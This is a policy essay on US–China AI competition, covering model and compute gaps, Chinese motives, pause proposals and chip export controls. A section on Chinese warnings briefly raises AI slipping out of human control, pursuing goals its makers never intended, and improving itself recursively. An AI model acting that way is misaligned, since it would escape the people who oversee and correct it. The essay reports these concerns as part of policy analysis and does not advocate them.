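# Can the United States dissuade China from developing AI? The limits of unilateral restraint and the terms of a mutual one

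## What would it mean to dissuade China, and where does the competition stand?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build the most capable systems, Chinese companies are some months behind, and both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military power. To strategists, dissuasion means changing what a rival expects to gain from a capability so that it decides not to start, or not to continue, building it. Whether the United States could dissuade China from developing AI depends on the kind of AI, because the term covers everything from translation apps to machines that nobody has built yet.

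The term "dissuasion" comes from American defense planning. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld introduced it in the 2001 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, which lists "dissuading future military competition" as one of four goals, along with assuring allies, deterring threats and defeating enemies. In their 2008 study *Dissuasion Strategy*, Andrew Krepinevich and Robert Martinage of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, describe "significant uncertainty and even confusion" over what dissuasion is and how it differs from deterrence.

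The simplest difference between deterrence and dissuasion is timing. Deterrence usually concerns a rival that already has forces and might use them; the Department of Defense described it in 2001 as the capacity to "swiftly defeat attacks and impose severe penalties". Dissuasion comes earlier, while the rival is still deciding what to build, and the word "future" in the 2001 goal reflects this. A government can drop a program easily if it has not yet spent the money, trained the engineers or created companies that depend on the program. Once it has done those things, as China did years ago for most kinds of AI, anyone making the same argument must overcome a large domestic interest in continuing.

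Rumsfeld's planners also expected to dissuade rivals mainly by building American advantages so large that competing looked hopeless. A proposal to dissuade China by holding back has the same goal but the opposite method.

Suppose China plans a data center to train a model stronger than any that exists. To dissuade China, the United States could try to convince Chinese leaders that they would gain little from the model, for instance by sharing evidence that nobody can yet control such a system. Deterrence would mean threatening to punish China for going ahead or to make the project fail, for instance by sabotaging the site. Denial would mean withholding inputs China needs, such as chips, and where it works, it does not depend on what China wants. Unilateral restraint would mean ordering American companies not to train a model of that size, with no matching commitment from China. Under reciprocal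 restraint, both countries would forgo such a model, and each would keep to the limit only as long as the other did. Neither kind of restraint is dissuasion in itself, but either might dissuade China if it changed what Chinese leaders expect to gain by continuing.

### What China might give up, and by when

Giving up all AI is the most the United States could ask of China, and no American concession would come close to compensating for it. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). AI is also entering China's manufacturing economy, which installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

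A limit on frontier models, those among the most capable that exist at a given time, would touch far fewer firms. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known. But these firms now have shareholders. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests AI models.)

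Asking China not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, is a different request, because neither country has it. China would have nothing to dismantle, and the old condition for dissuasion, that the rival has not yet committed itself, may still hold in part. The United States could also ask China to forgo particular military uses of AI, such as letting software decide on a nuclear launch. Forgoing one of these uses would not hurt Chinese business, but foreigners can hardly see the code involved because it is on military computers.

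The short term here runs to the end of 2028 and the medium term to the mid-2030s. They differ mainly in chip manufacture. Making the densest chips requires advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. US export controls keep these machines out of China, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect China's own versions to arrive only after 2030. China therefore has to rely on chips it can buy, smuggle or make on older equipment through the short term, but that may change in the medium term.

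### How far behind the Chinese models are

In late November 2026, the three highest-ranked public models on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, were all American: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The strongest Chinese model was probably Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Like most leading Chinese models, it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it.

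Several groups have tried to estimate how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and looks for when an American model first matched a new Chinese model's score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 when it came out in November 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored almost 147 in April of that year, so the lag was about seven months. CAISI (2026) runs its own tests, some of them unpublished, and looks for the American model closest in ability to a given Chinese one. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same for hacking skills alone.

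Artificial Analysis publishes index scores in points, not lags in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) converts the points to months for June. For December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the gap in points on Artificial Analysis's index and a lag in days from a different index.

| Source and date | Chinese model | Gap |
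|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | the best at each date | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months overall, about 4 in hacking |
| Clark, on AISI's tests, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months, hacking only |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days; 11 to 12 points |

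Much of the disagreement comes from asking two different questions, how long ago an American model reached the level of today's Chinese model and how far the best American model has advanced since. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June. GPT-5.4 had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60. The gap in points also jumps with every release. On 26 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). By 4 December it was 11 or 12 points behind because American companies had released new models.

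The choice of tests matters at least as much. In April 2026, Stanford's index put the two countries' best models 2.7% apart, while CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it eight months behind. Both can be right, because models of different ability can all score near the maximum on easy tests. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of a set of school math competition problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 99.5%. On an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Developers can also tune a model to tests they have seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI's unpublished test put it well below the older Opus 4.6.

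CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, so it helps that Epoch AI, which is not part of that government, found a similar average. Outside observers disagreed over whether the gap narrowed in mid-2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought it had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi judged that the model did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and noted that its preliminary Epoch score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

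The gap also differs by skill. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reported. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

Some widely quoted figures measure something other than the gap between countries. For example, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones. Readers mistake the result for a national gap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it leaves out China's closed models. Every figure in the table is also based on models that outsiders can test. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap is probably somewhat wider.

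If tests that developers cannot prepare for are the better guide, the best Chinese models were about six months behind in the middle of 2026, give or take two months. The autumn's American releases have more likely widened that gap than narrowed it. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could be as long as nine months, partly because of chip controls. All these estimates describe the raw lead, which is how long ago the United States had what China has now, not how long China would need to catch up if the Americans stopped.

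### The gap in computing power

The gap is far larger in compute, the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The gap in new production is wider still. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against roughly 6 million from the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's flagship chip does about a seventh of the work of Nvidia's B300. Combining the differences in chip numbers and performance, Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

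*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite photographs and worked out how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They arrived at about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison. The margin of error is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed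 Horinger.

China is short of advanced chips, not buildings or electricity. Everlyn and colleagues put the capacity of data centers of every kind at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) anticipated this split, predicting that Chinese models would catch up within the year while the United States kept its lead in total compute. The prediction about models was premature, but the United States has kept its compute lead. A little of the contrast comes from measuring one gap as a 25-fold shortfall and the other as a six-month delay. Even measured as a delay, though, the hardware gap is much longer than six months, since Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia.

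One reason is that a country does not train its best model on all its chips. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to companies and purposes outside the frontier laboratories. A Chinese developer needs one big cluster, and China has several. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their peak for ninety days, they would complete roughly 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly four times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of what OpenAI used to train GPT-5 in 2025. The compute gap instead affects how many experiments a laboratory can run at once and how many customers it can serve.

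Chinese developers have also needed less compute for a given result. By Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the operations used for GPT-5, and it scored 145 against GPT-5's 150. Some of that efficiency comes from good engineering and some from coming second. Methods spread from the leader to the follower, a process known as diffusion, and a developer that reaches the same ability six months later pays much less for it. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology.

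The remaining help is American, and much of it reached China against Washington's wishes. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (plausibly between 290,000 and 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centers abroad (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). They have trained models on the outputs of stronger American models too, a practice called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted this way.

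That finding comes from politicians who also recommend penalties for the practice. Lambert's account of Kimi K3 differs, crediting Moonshot with scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and architecture. No published estimate shows how much of the credit belongs to copying and how much to engineering. The split matters for any plan to hold back, because if the United States stopped, China would run short of material to copy, which would slow it only to the extent that it depends on copying.

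## Why does China develop AI, and which of its reasons depend on the United States?

If the United States halted AI development, Chinese developers would have less to copy, but they would continue if they still had reason to. Chinese leaders have published most of their reasons. Economic growth and control at home have almost nothing to do with what American laboratories do. Self-reliance, military strength and influence abroad all involve the United States, but only the military motive would clearly weaken if American AI advanced more slowly, and only if the slowdown extended to the American armed forces.

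### Growth and control at home

In its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $140 billion). In August 2025 it issued the "AI Plus" opinions, which direct officials to put AI to use in manufacturing, health care, research and government. They set a target of more than 90% use of AI devices and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) by 2030.

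China's president, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 with a speech titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). In it, he called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and said the core industries of the "smart economy" had already reached a trillion yuan or more, though he may not have counted the same industries as the planners of 2017.

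The most urgent purpose of AI Plus is to lift the economy and cope with an aging population, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer. Factories that cannot find workers need robots regardless of what American AI companies do. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) describes local governments offering funding and rent cuts to AI businesses that move in. An American pause might slow the arrival of new methods, but much of this work can be done with cheap models that already exist.

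An American pause could be good for Chinese companies' business. MiniMax, one of China's leading AI developers, earns roughly 70% of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad, according to *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay by Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China. MiniMax would find customers more easily if its American competitors paused. Graylin also thinks Chinese laboratories compete with each other far more than they coordinate. One that paused because OpenAI had paused would lose ground to its Chinese competitors.

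Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described that pressure in a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu expects that within a year AI will write specialized code as well as he does. He keeps working on it because, even if he stopped, other companies' models would improve and end his career.

China's internal security motive for developing AI depends on the United States even less. In the 2017 plan, the State Council described AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability because it could detect shifts in the public mood early and let the authorities act first. This surveillance requires cameras, data and dependable software, but rarely the world's strongest model. American decisions about training runs would not reduce the Communist Party's interest in it.

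### Chips, armed forces and influence abroad

China's pursuit of self-reliance is a response to American control over supplies rather than to the speed of American research. China has been trying to build a chip industry for decades, and in 2014 the government set a goal of leading the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that two waves of American restrictions, one under the first Trump administration and one in 2022 and 2023, then "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. If American laboratories stopped all training runs but the controls stayed, this motive would be as strong as before.

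China's drive to make its own chips might survive even the end of US export controls. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the US government had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. The terms were unattractive because Washington would take a share of the revenue and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. But the paper also argues that China was unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on suppliers it regarded as insecure. President Donald Trump gave much the same explanation, saying that the Chinese "want to develop their own".

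China's military motive depends most on what the United States does. Chinese strategists write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which one side uses AI in its weapons, planning and command to decide and act faster than the other. The government's 2019 defense white paper described such warfare as on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up its development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Chinese planners compare their forces with those of the United States because it is the country most able to intervene in a war over Taiwan. If American forces stopped adopting AI, and China could confirm it, Chinese commanders would have less reason to adopt it quickly.

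A halt to frontier training would not stop the US military's use of AI from growing, at least not soon. Graylin notes that the military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive networks, so models that existed before a pause would keep entering service for a year or more after it began. On 1 May 2026 the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. Chinese officers would therefore see the US military use more AI during a pause. AI would also appeal to them regardless of what the United States did, because China has not fought a major war since 1979 and few of its commanders have combat experience.

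China develops AI partly to gain standing abroad, and U.S. restraint would strengthen that reason. The German broadcaster DW reported that in July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Chinese companies were already well established in those countries. *Divergence without divorce* (Chen and Chen, 2025) reports that by 2024 Alibaba's cloud business had deployed its Qwen models at more than 10,000 firms in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

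Assessing Xi's speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes China's open models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, particularly while Americans offer no cheap, open alternative. An American slowdown would improve that chance.

### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

None of these motives requires superintelligence, but many people in Washington believe that China is racing to build it, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. This belief predates most of the evidence. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that his claim was a sales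 pitch.

There is now better evidence that China is pursuing AGI, most of it from companies. The leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all said they are pursuing it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal, and the company plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. China's new five-year plan includes a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Those who believe in a race also point to Chinese military writing, because armed forces that expect to win by thinking faster have an obvious use for AI that can think better than any person.

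Chan disagrees, and told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy. AI Plus supports him, because it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan's phrase is weaker evidence of a race than it looks in English, since the Chinese term for AGI can equally mean "general-purpose AI". In his July speech Xi compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through whole economies over decades and gave no country a permanent victory.

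Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told the publication Transformer he does not see an "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI in most Chinese discussion. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

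Chinese companies spend less on AI than American ones, but the reason is less clear. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than four times what Alibaba plans to invest in an average year, and the four largest American builders of data centers planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chinese companies may spend less because they care less about AGI, or because they cannot get the chips and capital. Chan gives both explanations. If the lack of chips and capital matters more, China's preference for adoption is partly a response to that shortage, and it could fade in the 2030s if Chinese factories begin to produce advanced chips in large numbers.

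The H200 case is more revealing because the Chinese government had a choice: it required companies to seek its approval before buying the chips. The American licenses covered up to 750,000 of them, each about as fast as an H100 and with more memory. Buying all of them would have increased China's AI computing power by more than a third, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the country's stock at the end of 2025. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and expected it to decide the balance of power, would very likely have approved the purchases quickly. China might still be competing over a longer period, in which a domestic chip industry matters more than one year's extra computing power.

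On this evidence, the Chinese state is probably not racing to build superintelligence, although several Chinese companies would like to build it. Transformer also reports no concerted government effort to pool the country's compute, which a state-led attempt would require. But the state could change course quickly. Graylin, who thinks the story of an AI race is mostly wrong, accepts that the government can direct these companies when it believes critical national interests are at stake, and that it has already pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

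Each reading has consequences for American policy. If Chinese leaders do think that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, American restraint would give them a chance to build it first. They would have strong reason to take that chance unless they feared superintelligence itself. A mutual limit would stop them from building it, but it would also stop the United States, and an American superintelligence is presumably the outcome they would most want to avoid.

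If China's leaders mainly want AI to be widely adopted, American restraint at the frontier would leave nearly all of their motives in place, because factories, hospitals and police forces would want AI just as much. A mutual limit on superintelligence alone would hardly interfere with their plans, since it would not affect chatbots, industrial robots or the open models that Chinese companies offer abroad. Where negotiators drew the line would matter a great deal, because a ban on agents that can do a week of engineering work unaided would interfere with the core of AI Plus. Even if a limit left their plans mostly intact, officials who think superintelligence is remote would see little benefit in forbidding it, and might ask for something in return, such as access to chips.

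### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Chinese leaders have begun to talk about losing control of AI, a concern the United States can appeal to. "Controllable" has long been a standard word in Chinese AI policy, but it can refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology. In January 2026 Xi warned the Politburo about loss of control over future technologies in general. In a speech in Shanghai in July, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, says this was his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically.

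Xi returned to the subject at the White House on 24 September, saying at the arrival ceremony that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted this with Trump's post the same day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", apparently a rejection of new restrictions. *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), an account of the talks by the state news agency Xinhua, includes offers to continue a dialogue and to work together against misuse, but no proposal to slow down.

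In addition to officials' speeches, the Chinese government published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework in September 2026. It covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks that use frontier models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The minister of state security has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between the Chinese government and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, according to The News International.

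It is uncertain how much of this reflects fear of AI itself. Arcesati finds no clear sign that Chinese leaders share Western safety researchers' worry that a capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before Xi's speech, seemed to define human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgment and power. But Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are near the frontier. If she is right, Chinese interest in limits may grow as Chinese AI improves, and a policy that kept China far behind could delay that interest. By December 2026, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought the Chinese industry was finding it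 harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

Chinese scholars who have written about an actual pause are mostly skeptical. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together if each could verify what the others were doing. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai replied with a long critique, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They wrote that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". They also doubted that inspectors could detect training inside private data centers, and expected several generations of models to appear before diplomats finished a treaty. These objections would apply equally to a Chinese proposal.

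### Why American proposals look like containment

Other objections concern who is making the proposal. Anthropic published it three days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and within a week it had released two new frontier models. The Fudan researchers suspected that the warning also served as advertising. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone cheaply.

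The content of the proposals arouses even more suspicion. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development, which he said would "require cooperation with China". In the same essay he asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he was asking China to stay behind.

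*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The ministry thus treated one executive's personal views as if they were White House policy. A foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), warned against "vicious competition". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms.

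The White House was not asking for a slowdown, and Trump dismissed the idea the day after the essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". But American officials have encouraged the Chinese reading in other ways. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and called keeping that lead "of utmost importance". The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was in Shanghai when the plan came out. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting there had complained that such language made it very hard to argue for safety rules inside China.

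This suspicion also exists outside China. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, urges readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to use it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China.

The effect of a limit on China would depend on how it was designed. If both countries accepted a ceiling at the level of the best American models, Chinese companies could keep improving until they reached it. If both countries froze development where it stood, the American lead would become permanent. Chip controls would make a ceiling work more like a freeze, because Chinese developers would be allowed to reach the ceiling but would have less compute to do it with. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised this difficulty in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*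 (2026). If the United States wants China's help with safety at the frontier while restricting the computing power needed to work there, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

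## Have chip export controls slowed China or changed its aims?

Chip export controls are a form of denial, and they are the main American attempt to affect China's AI from outside. Since October 2022 they have greatly reduced China's computing power and probably slowed its models somewhat. There is no evidence that they have weakened China's desire for AI, and they have almost certainly made it more eager to produce its own chips.

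### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It limits sales of AI chips, the machines that make them, and the special memory they need.

BIS scores each chip on its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Any data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license for sale to China.

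The limits on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect. Factories print the densest chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that do this. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked ASML from selling them to China since 2019. Chinese factories use older machines that have to print the finest layers in several passes, and each pass adds cost and defects. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, is therefore stuck at the 7-nanometer generation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Taiwan's TSMC began mass-producing chips of that generation in 2018.

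High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor. An AI chip calculates faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so without these stacks it spends much of its time idle. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all the world's supply. Washington can restrict the Korean companies' exports because it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

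### From October 2022 to December 2026

For the first two years, Nvidia designed chips that fell just inside the limits, and BIS kept tightening them. The October 2022 rules covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed, and the rules then covered both chips. Nvidia next offered the H20, which scores only about 2,400 on BIS's measure of processing power but has fast memory and runs trained models well. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory itself.

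The Trump administration has tightened and then loosened chip export controls. It halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company is allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

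In November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls again. Until then the controls had covered the sale of chips but not their rental, so a Chinese company could legally train a model on banned chips rented in Malaysia. BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the rule's terms. Exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use the chips to provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s, or less than 1% of the Horinger campus. Sites that operate as one system count together toward the threshold. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia,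 Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American buyers. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a license.

As of December 2026, Chinese companies can buy some H200s if both governments agree. They cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and they need American permission to rent large numbers of them abroad.

### How much computing power China has lost

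The Council on Foreign Relations made very generous assumptions about Huawei's production, including two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, but still found that Huawei's total output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The 2026 figure matches the estimate by Somala and Bye. The percentage falls even as Huawei's production grows, because Nvidia is making more chips and improving them faster.

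Memory is the tightest constraint for now. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its actual output this year is about 4% of Nvidia's, so most of its current production seems to depend on foreign memory, either stockpiled or smuggled. China is building memory factories quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three-fold to nine-fold. This would offset much of China's gain in memory supply, which is why Huawei's output using only Chinese memory would stay so low.

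The controls did not cause all of this gap, since Chinese chipmakers were already behind in 2022. But without the controls, that lag would have mattered much less, because Chinese companies could have kept buying from Nvidia. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted markets had been providing 20–25% of its data-center revenue. China now has about 10% of the AI computing power installed since 2022, including smuggled chips. On that rough comparison, the controls have cut China's share by about half.

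Chinese executives describe the chip shortage as serious. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favor of tighter controls, quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company calling the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic competes with these companies and chose the quotation to support its case. But Lee, who has no such stake, also said in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that China's top AI companies want American chips for work that Chinese chips cannot yet do.

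The effect on models is much harder to see. Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average between 2023 and 2025, and by about six in mid-2026, so almost four years of controls have not clearly lengthened the lag. Without the controls, China might have caught up by now. Nobody has measured how many months of the lag are due to the controls, and workarounds make that harder to do.

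### Smuggling, renting and distillation

The research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million of them. That is higher than Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents but well within its range.

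Some of the known cases are very large. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. American and Singaporean authorities have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of sending Nvidia chips on to China.

The Megaspeed case also shows that Washington does not always enforce its rules as strictly as it could. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In November 2026, Bessent complained that the department had been slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held off to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

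Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them because it was thought to be legal. Anthropic's paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The November rule targets this business, and SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud deals that customers delayed or canceled after the rule came out. The firm thinks Chinese developers may move their training to China and use foreign data centers to serve customers. If they do, they will have to train on Huawei's chips, smuggled chips or the few H200s that China lets in.

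Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, gets around the controls without extra chips. American companies block Chinese users, so Chinese laboratories collect the American models' answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic is the alleged victim and a competitor, but some of its evidence comes from Chinese sources. A state-owned news outlet called distillation the "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut that saves them from creating their own data.

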